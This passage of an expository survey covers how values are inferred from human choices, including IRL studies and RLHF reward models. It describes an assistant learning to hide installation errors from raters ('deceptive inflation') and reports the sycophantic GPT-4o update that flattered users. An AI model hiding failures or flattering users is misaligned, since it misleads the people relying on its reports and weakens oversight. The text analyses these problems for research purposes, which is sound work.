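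This is strong evidence that the assistant helps, but weaker evidence that it helps because the players' beliefs were wrong. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts late would play much like one who thinks the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues accept a similar alternative, that people may know the real physics but be unable to plan with it. An assistant that only slowed the craft down might also have helped, but the study did not test one.

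The difference may not matter for landing a spacecraft, but it matters more when the goal is unknown. Reddy and colleagues tested this case only in simulation, on a 7-by-7 grid where the simulated user had mixed up the buttons and might press "left" while expecting to move down. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the buttons, failed to recover the rewards. It succeeded after the researchers first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than random guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which Reddy and colleagues connect with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their own algorithm can in principle also work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

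### Measuring how reliably people choose

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured the rationality parameter β. Researchers often set β to 1 for every kind of evidence, although people may find it much harder to demonstrate a task than to say which of two attempts is better.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. On the short-sighted walker's first trip, for example, one poor choice all but ruled out the truth at β = 10. If option A is worth 1 more than option B to someone and they pick B by mistake, the choice favours the hypothesis that B is worth 1 more than A by 22,000 to one at β = 10, 2.7 to one at β = 1 and only 1.1 to one at β = 0.1. An observer who assumes a low β also learns slowly from good choices, but never rules out the truth because of one bad choice. Ghosal and colleagues prove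 that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes.

Seven people took part in their user study. Each participant saw a list of the points that each tile colour on a 10-by-10 grid was worth, with 250 more for reaching a goal square, and this list served as the "true" preference. For each of five different lists, participants steered a marker across the grid five times and compared five pairs of ready-made routes. The steering was deliberately awkward. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

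Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four of the lists and used it to infer the points on the fifth, then repeated this for every list. The comparison was with the same method at β = 1:

| Evidence used | Result of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | better inference | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Both, with the program choosing what to ask for | better inference | 0.0001 |

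Fitting β hardly mattered for the comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. It mattered most when the program chose its own questions, since β then affects both how it interprets an answer and which question it asks. In simulations where people were much more reliable at comparing than at steering, a program that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly. The p-values indicate that chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but they don't measure how large the differences were. Seven people are also too few to show how much β varies in the population.

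Fitting β can also help when people's mistakes are systematic, but not always. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it reduced the loss for short-sighted people and for people who care mostly about the most intense moment, but made little difference for optimists. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model with a fitted β reproduced behaviour closely, and the fitted value hardly varied across reward functions. The inferred rewards were still worse than those from a model that included the bias, because every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally well. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't guarantee that the inferred rewards are accurate.

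The calibration step, in which the person pursues a known reward function, is the hardest part to transfer to people's own values. Ghosal and colleagues describe it as "incepting" a reward function into someone's head, and say this may be difficult in some settings. Units are also a problem, because a β estimated from the grid measures how strongly a difference of one point affects a participant's choices. To use it for a choice between two jobs, we would have to know how many points the difference between them is worth to that person, which is what we want to infer.

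### Objectives that people neglect

People can also be reliable about one aspect of a task and careless about another, which a single β cannot represent. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee keeps the mug well away from the laptop but ignores how close it gets to people. If the robot takes these demonstrations at face value, it will infer that distance to people is unimportant.

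Their method gives each aspect its own rationality parameter, which is zero for aspects the person ignored. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected aspect. It can also tell the person which aspect to look at.

In the user study, Merker and colleagues told 12 participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human. They also showed the participants three movements that scored well under the reward function the researchers had chosen as the true one. Each participant answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting beliefs and with and without the explanation. The score was the true reward of the movements the robot would then select.

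Both changes had large effects. The corrected beliefs accounted for 92% of the variation in scores left after excluding the study's other sources of variation (a partial η² of 0.92), and the explanation accounted for 87% on the same measure. Together they improved the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. But Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected aspects in every condition, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself. They also assumed values for the rationality parameters instead of fitting them to the participants' answers.

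Assigning a goal is harder here than in Lunar Lander. The instructions named four objectives, but participants had to work out the balance between them from three examples. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted aspect, and another preferred to balance all of them. If someone answers according to their own view that spilling coffee on a laptop is worse than brushing past a person, the study counts any difference from the assigned balance as an error in the inferred reward. In simulations with one neglected aspect, robots that directed attention to it did well at first but got worse as they asked more questions, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that aspect against the others.

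### Habits, and what they reveal

Researchers can test whether a model predicts what people will do next, instead of using it to recover their goals. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) did this in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward function is again the game's score.

They start from the weakness that Shah described to Filan, that the Boltzmann model treats a repeated mistake as a series of accidents. For the driver in the first section, the back road is worth 5.40 and the motorway 4.68. If the driver takes the motorway four evenings running, most of us would expect the same on the fifth, but the model with β = 1 still gives the motorway a 33% chance, because the known values have not changed.

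Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Past actions then give evidence about which policy the person has. Suppose only two policies are possible, one that takes the back road on 90% of evenings and one that takes the motorway on 90%. Their values per trip are 5.33 and 4.75, so at β = 1 the back-road policy starts with a probability of 64%. Four evenings on the motorway are 6,561 times as probable under the motorway policy as under the back-road policy. After observing them, the model assigns the motorway policy a probability of almost 100% and predicts the motorway with a probability of about 90%.

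Overcooked has far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate varied policies that score well. Training required the rules of the game but no human data. They then predicted each player's next action from that player's earlier actions in the same recording, which lasted less than three minutes. They compared these predictions with those of the ordinary Boltzmann model, a program trained to play optimally, and a program trained to imitate other human players. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model and the optimal player predicted no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan's model did nearly as well as the imitator, which needed much more data.

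Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial teammates using each model of human play. The teammates based on the new model did better than those based on the Boltzmann model, but the test paired them with a program that imitated people. Giving the teammates a memory, so that they could adapt to their partner's habits, made little difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the models of Laidlaw and Dragan, Evans, and Reddy all assume that the person's policy stays the same. This may be reasonable for short games. Reddy and colleagues' players, when playing without the assistant, on average mildly disagreed that they had improved over time (3.08 out of 7). The assumption is less safe for a record that covers years.

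Laidlaw and Dragan argue that the ordinary Boltzmann model cannot yield the right rewards if it fails to explain behaviour even when the rewards are known, and that their more accurate model should therefore improve reward inference. They leave the second claim to future work. The first is a serious criticism of standard IRL, since the failure occurred with real people pursuing a known goal. But the driver example shows why the second doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose the observer doesn't know which road is better and considers only two hypotheses, that the motorway is worth 0.72 more than the other road or that it is worth 0.72 less. Four motorway evenings favour the first hypothesis by about 18 to one under the ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1. Under the two-policy model they favour it by only 1.8 to one, and a thousand motorway evenings would not strengthen the evidence. Once we allow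 for habit, repeated choices are mostly evidence about the habit. This caution may be justified, but it means we can predict choices much better with a model and still learn less about values from them.

### Prediction on a large scale

More data makes the difference between predicting choices and inferring values easier to see. Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected a very large set of human choices between gambles and used machine learning to search for theories that better predict those choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a language model on choices from many psychology experiments, so that it could predict what people do in new ones.

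Such models are valuable for psychology, but they only bring researchers closer to Christiano's lookup table, which does not show which choices are mistakes. Suppose one of them predicts with certainty that a woman will buy a $1 lottery ticket every week, with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $500. The prediction is the same whether she overestimates her chances or finds a week of hoping worth the 50 cents she loses on average, but a financial assistant should talk her out of buying the tickets only in the first case.

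Liu and colleagues (2024) found that language models, which also have to interpret what people do, assume people are more rational than they are. The models' predictions of human choices between gambles were closer to choosing the highest expected value than to what people had chosen. An assistant with this tendency would be inclined to read the woman's weekly ticket as evidence of what she wants. Liu and colleagues tested models available in 2024, so the finding may not hold for those of 2026.

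Liu and colleagues also found that language models and people infer similar preferences from a person's choices. People, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally when they interpret behaviour. So an algorithm can closely match human observers, as Evans and colleagues' algorithm did, even when the observers misjudge how people choose.

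## The comparisons that train language models

Developers of chatbots also collect human choices in bulk, but prediction is only their first step. They infer a reward function from the choices and then train a system to maximise it. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), works like this:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one.
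2. Developers train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that accounts for the raters' picks.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The rationality model enters at step 2, and it is normally the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

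−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Here r is the score, and σ turns a difference in scores into the probability of the rater's pick. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the loss is smallest when that answer scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher, the same calculation we made for the cake in the canteen. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that developers typically use one constant β for all raters and questions.

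*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves out the reward model. It relies on a fact about step 3. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal trained model writes each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). We can therefore calculate the scores from how the probabilities changed:

r(A) − r(B) = λ × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

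where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, λ is 0.5, and 80% of raters prefer A. The ideal trained model then writes A 16 times as often as B. As Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, DPO changes how the language model learns but keeps the same link between choices and rewards.

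If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons between complete sequences of events determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2023, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) recount in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Knowing these totals is enough to work out the best policy, provided that the raters see everything that happened.

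Developers' documents from 2025 describe human preferences as one of several sources of reward. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models lists fixed rules, a language model that checks answers against a reference, and a reward model fitted to human preferences. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. Neither company says how much weight human judgements carry or gives the formula behind its reward model. Researchers in 2026, including Xing as well as Horter and colleagues, still treat Bradley–Terry as the standard choice.

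Chatbots trained this way are useful to many people, which is good evidence that the reward model can distinguish most helpful answers from unhelpful ones. The exponential formula need not be right for this, since Skalse and Abate showed that it is enough for people to choose the best option most often. But developers often judge success by whether people prefer the new chatbot's answers, and if raters overlook a kind of error during training, other people will probably overlook it in the test too. Practical success is therefore weak evidence about answers whose faults are hard to notice, and those become more common as chatbots take on work that raters struggle to check.

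### Votes that split evenly

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a lease, and 57% of raters prefer one summary to another. The Bradley–Terry model interprets this as a small difference in value. But the second summary may have left out a clause that lets the landlord double the rent, and most raters may have missed the omission. Xing calls the first case *hard because close* and the second *hard because hidden*, and describes both with one formula:

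ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after considering everything relevant. β ≥ 0 is the attention the rater gives this comparison. η is a *default*, a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. If η = 0, the rater has the same 57% chance of choosing the better answer when Δ = 0.3 with full attention (β = 1) as when Δ = 3 with very little (β = 0.1).

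The formula comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of studying the options. Xing uses it as a simplified description of votes without fully deriving it, because the theory predicts choices given particular evidence, not the overall share of votes.

#### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If β is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, attention does no harm, because it multiplies all the fitted scores by the same number. It causes trouble when it varies between comparisons. To test whether any scores could reproduce the votes exactly, we can add up the log-odds around a loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A). If the votes come from scores, the sum is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the votes if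 and only if every loop adds up to zero.

Suppose lease summary A is complete but dense, B is readable but omits one clause, and C is readable but omits two, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters can easily compare B with C because both are short, but they find it hard to check A against either. The table applies Xing's three-item example to this case, with the same number of votes on each pair.

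| Comparison | True difference | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better summary | Votes predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right in every comparison, but the margins around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of 0, so no scores fit them exactly. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's, so a chatbot trained on these scores learns to leave out a clause.

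A reward model can pass the test and still be wrong. If raters consistently favour a familiar format, the default model adds a fixed bonus to the score of each answer in that format. These bonuses cancel around every loop of comparisons, so the test doesn't detect that the fitted scores combine value and format.

Xing's *non-identification* proposition goes further, showing that any values can fit any votes, with any non-negative amounts of attention, if we set the defaults to η = (observed log-odds) − β × (difference in the chosen values). We could declare summary C the best and attribute every vote against it to a default. If we rule out defaults, any values that agree with each majority still fit, so A could be worth 2 or 200. Attention and defaults together correspond to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and Xing concludes that neither more votes nor a larger reward model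 can separate them from value.

Even when we know β, low attention makes votes far less informative. Xing proves that the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²). For a difference of Δ = 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, we need at least 4 votes at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1.

#### Evidence from Chatbot Arena and from response times

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs reduced the data from 57,477 comparisons of 64 chatbots to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total, measured by weighted squares. In simulations where voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this share averaged 2.5% by chance and reached 4.2% less than 1% of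 the time.

So a single score per chatbot does not fully explain these votes. But the misfit is very small, about 0.001 bits per vote after a rough correction for chance, and it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win each. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, and Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern. A small misfit also does not show that the scores track value, because consistent defaults leave no misfit at all.

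The other dataset, from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues (2017), measured the true difference. In it, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. How strongly choices depended on the true difference, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold between participants. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer. The time taken carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of true difference, though this may be partly because people look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

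Xing suggests that companies record how long raters take, which would be cheap and could show which close votes deserve a second look. The tilted bars were in plain view, but a rater who never notices the missing clause has no reason to hesitate, so response times may fail in the cases that matter most.

### Pooling raters who want different things

Developers usually train one reward model on the answers of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, what instructions they had, and lapses in their judgement.

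Their main theorem shows that if the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to such data and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. This explains the lease summaries. B ranks above A because it wins an average of 64% of its votes, while A wins 60%. B's average is higher because it beats C so easily.

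In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and its customers are mostly from high-income families. Suppose that 80% of customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so mentioning it is worth −1 to them. To the other 20%, it is worth 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but mentioning the grant loses 80% of the votes and gets a score of −1.39, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

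Nobody in this example chooses badly, but the votes don't reveal how much each person cares. They would be the same if the grant were worth 0.1 to the low-income students, in which case leaving it out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are. Bradley–Terry does rank the options by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving more weight to strong preferences is risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then decide. And because Borda count is a voting rule, raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

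Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

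| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range alone did not help. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers on which the two halves of the data disagree. This is sensible for dangerous requests, but the designers chose to treat disagreement this way and did not learn it from the comparisons. The test also measured only the reward models' preferences, and no chatbot was trained on them.

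Later work has treated RLHF as a problem of *social choice*, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) lists several follow-ups, including Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), which showed that changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can force the scores to agree with majority preferences. That would put lease summary A above B, but it would not help the students who need the Pell Grant, because they are in the minority.

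Majority preferences can also conflict with one another. Suppose that three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log-odds around this loop add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. Dong and colleagues use votes like these to show that pooled preferences may not fit any reward function.

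Dong and colleagues also study how this depends on the features that the reward model can distinguish. A model that can't tell A from C must give them the same score, so it can't reproduce the votes between them. A model that can tell all three answers apart still can't match the votes, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. They split a reward model's error into a part due to missing features, which shrinks as the model distinguishes more, and a part due to inconsistent preferences, which tends to grow. In experiments with synthetic preferences and with ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same split applies to DPO.

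A reward model with more features can ignore the extra ones, so its best possible fit can't be worse. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the scores or from limits they placed on them, and it doesn't show that developers should want coarser reward models. The firmer result is that cycles leave an error that no single score per answer can remove. Even a close fit would show only that the scores reproduce the pooled votes.

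### Raters who see only part of the work

A chatbot that browses websites or installs software does much of its work where the user can't see it. Lang and colleagues studied what RLHF learns when raters judge such work from partial evidence. They assume that a rater forms beliefs about what probably happened, then applies the Boltzmann rule to each option's expected value under those beliefs. They consider this optimistic, since real raters also make other mistakes.

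In their main example, an assistant can try to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose that the installation works half the time and that a success is worth 6 to the user. Not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user finds out later. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant didn't try or that it hid a failure, and so values the outcome at −3.

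| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

Standard RLHF assumes that raters' choices reflect what really happened, so it rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that a policy looks better than the truly best one because raters overestimate it more. The effect depends on how suspicious the raters are. If they thought 90% of silent logs concealed a failure, they would value silence at −5.4, below a visible error, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors.

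A rater's suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log, and the rater takes this to mean the assistant did nothing. RLHF then trains the assistant to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking bad. Assuming that what raters see is fully determined by what happened, they prove that if RLHF ranks a policy that isn't truly optimal above those that are, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same holds for DPO.

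Modelling the raters' beliefs correctly can sometimes avoid this. In four small simulated tests, a reward learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy in three cases where standard RLHF failed, although Lang and colleagues put one of the three down to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the comparisons reveal only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward function that gives a high reward to success with the errors switched off fits the comparisons as well as the true one, and an assistant that maximises it will hide errors. When the comparisons do contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

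These examples are deliberately small, and their conclusions follow from the assumed values and beliefs. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from people with a limited view or limited time led to this kind of deceptive behaviour.

### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for comparisons in which a known bias probably misled the rater. Their method sets a level of trust for each comparison, whereas Hosseini and colleagues set one for each rater. The Linda problem is a standard example of such a bias. People read about a woman who was a committed student activist and then judge whether she is more likely to be "a bank teller" or "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Most pick the second, although everyone who fits the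 second description also fits the first.

For each comparison, a language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The rationality parameter is then

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. A comparison that the judge considers sound gets a β near 1, and a suspicious one gets a β near 0. D depends on the answer that the rater picked, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right still counts in full.

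Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions about cognitive biases, where each question had a correct and a biased answer. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these preferences, and used it to train a language model. On the larger set, with 2,900 test questions, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time. It had scored 42.4% before training, and it scored about 2% when trained with a fixed β instead. On the smaller set, with only 21 test questions, the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

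The size of a fixed β hardly mattered because the formula gives the biased answer the higher score at any positive β if three out of four raters prefer it. But with β = 0.1 for the biased picks and 0.9 for the sound ones, one sound pick has more influence at the start of training than three biased ones combined.

This is a large effect, and the method still works when biased picks outnumber sound ones five to one (53.5%). But it depends on the judge to recognise biases that misled the raters. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge did little better than guessing, it was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each type to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong,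 so the method relied on a small number of anchor questions with known answers.

The questions also had right answers that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. We can show that the popular answer to the Linda problem is an error without knowing anything about the rater's values. A judge would have no comparable way to tell whether a canteen customer's preference for cake is a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. They defend their method by saying that it intervenes only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That restriction limits how far we can extend the method.

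### Errors that more data would not remove

Limited data and over-optimisation can both make a reward model wrong, but they have different remedies. With *limited data*, the reward model has too few comparisons to estimate what raters prefer, and it scores unfamiliar answers badly. More comparisons help. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training finds answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how reward models' scores drift away from the true reward as training optimises harder against them. Developers can limit the damage by training less hard against the reward model or by updating it with comparisons of the new answers.

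Neither remedy removes an error in the rationality model. In the lease example, summary B still ranks above summary A even with unlimited votes and no optimisation. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the reward model had the exact probability of every choice and the best policy was computed exactly, yet the assistant still learned to hide errors. Harder optimisation does make such errors more harmful, because a chatbot that mildly favours high-scoring answers will omit the clause only sometimes, while one that always picks the highest-scoring answer will omit it every time.

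It can be difficult to tell which error has occurred. Xing notes that reward models often give higher scores to longer answers. Good answers in the training data may also have tended to be long, with too little data for the model to separate length from quality, or raters may themselves prefer longer answers. We could find out by giving raters pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. If they have no preference, more comparisons of this kind will correct the reward model. If they prefer the longer ones, more comparisons will reinforce its mistake, unless people really do value length.

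#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that its users liked. On 25 April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or helpful. According to OpenAI's post in May, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April.

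OpenAI thinks several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called wrong.

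A thumbs-up does not compare two answers, so the training may not have used the Bradley–Terry formula. It still made the same underlying assumption, because it treated users' approval as evidence of what was good for them. In Xing's terms, people who enjoy agreement give agreeable answers a default advantage, and a loop test cannot detect an advantage that consistent. Testing the new version on users could not expose the problem either, since it measured approval again.

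Over-optimisation may have contributed, because users' slight tendency to approve of flattery makes a model strongly sycophantic if training rewards approval heavily enough. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' feedback and how much from the weight the company gave it. Limited data is a less likely cause, because more thumbs-up from people who enjoy being agreed with would have reinforced the same behaviour.

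## Extra data and assumptions that separate values from mistakes

Collecting more votes of the same kind can't remove a bias the voters share, so researchers who want to separate values from mistakes have turned to other evidence or added assumptions. Some measure more than the choice itself, some study tasks whose goal they already know, and some state what they will count as a mistake.

### How long a choice takes

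The canteen customer who picks cake on 80 days out of 100 seems, at the moment of choosing, to like cake more than salad on average. Even that conclusion needs an assumption, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose the customer prefers cake by 1 on the 80 cake days, and salad by 6 on the other 20, when they have an upset stomach. They then prefer salad by 0.4 on average. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that tastes vary symmetrically around their average, but the recorded choices fit both accounts equally well.

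Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace that assumption with a measurement. Psychologists have found many times that people decide faster when the options are further apart, even when the question is only which of two numbers is larger. If the customer strongly prefers salad on 20 days, the salad choices should be quick. We can conclude that cake is at least as good on average if, for every time t,

F_salad(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_cake(t)

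where p is the share of cake choices and F(t) is the share of a dish's choices that the customer makes within t seconds. For this customer p/(1 − p) is 4. Put as a count, at whatever second we stop the clock, the customer must have made at least as many cake choices as salad choices.

A customer chooses a dish within t seconds on exactly the days when that dish is better by more than some amount z, which is the same for cake and salad. If, for every z, cake is better by more than z on at least as many days as salad is, the average can't favour salad. When this condition fails, as it does for the customer with the upset stomach, we learn nothing about the average. The proof assumes only that decisions get faster as the difference grows.

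If tastes vary symmetrically, response times can rank two dishes that we have never seen the customer choose between. Suppose the customer picks soup over cake 75% of the time and soup over salad 80% of the time. Let m be the average advantage of soup over cake. By symmetry, the advantage exceeds 2m as often as the customer picks cake, which is 25% of the time. Larger advantages produce faster choices, so these cases are the fastest third of the choices of soup over cake, and the slowest of them took the time that corresponds to an advantage of 2m. For soup over salad, the same reasoning gives the slowest choice in the fastest quarter. If these times are three seconds for cake and two seconds for salad, soup has a bigger average advantage over salad than over cake, so the customer must prefer cake to salad.

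Which option has the higher average utility can depend on how we scale utility. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone whose liking for risk varies chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility, by 0.05, if we set the utility of the certain payment at 1 on every occasion. If we set the utility of winning 20 at 1 instead, the choices stay the same but the certain payment has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. Response times can help here only because the method assumes that decision speed depends on utility differences measured on the right scale.

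The theory also defines a person's true utility as the average of the utilities on which they act, so a bias that works in the same direction every day becomes part of it. The short-sighted customer, who counts half the later harm from cake, might choose it quickly, and their response times would then indicate that they prefer it, even though it is worth −1.23 to them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the usual finding that mistakes take longer. Companies that time their raters, as Xing suggests, would have the same problem.

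### Decisions with known odds

A decision can also reveal more when its outcome is uncertain and the observer knows the odds. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell (2021) studied how to infer from such decisions how bad someone finds each kind of error. Suppose Ines decides every morning whether to take an umbrella. Let a be how bad she finds carrying it on a dry day, and b how bad she finds getting wet. She should take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds a/(a + b). An observer who sees her take it at 30% and leave it at 20% can infer that she finds getting wet between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, she would never have to weigh the two errors, and her choices would fit any positive a and b.

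This method assumes that Ines takes the forecast at face value. If she treats a 30% chance as 50%, she may mind the two errors about equally, but we can't tell from her umbrella choices whether she does this. Laidlaw and Russell also considered people who ignore some available information. The observer then has to know which information they ignore, or work it out from further decisions under additional assumptions.

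### Grades as well as comparisons

Raters who compare answers never have to say whether either one is good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each answer a mean value r and a spread s, which shows how much raters disagree about it. If the values follow a bell curve, then

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

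where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 84% of raters prefer A, the difference in means may be 1 with a combined spread of 1, or 10 with a combined spread of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number, leaves all the votes unchanged. Neither change alters the ranking of answers. But if a prompt has only two answers, the ambiguity is much worse, since a single share of votes has to determine two means and two spreads.

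Their remedy is to ask two *anchor questions* about each answer on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the values at which an answer becomes acceptable and excellent, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the bell curve that correspond to the shares of raters who say yes. Then

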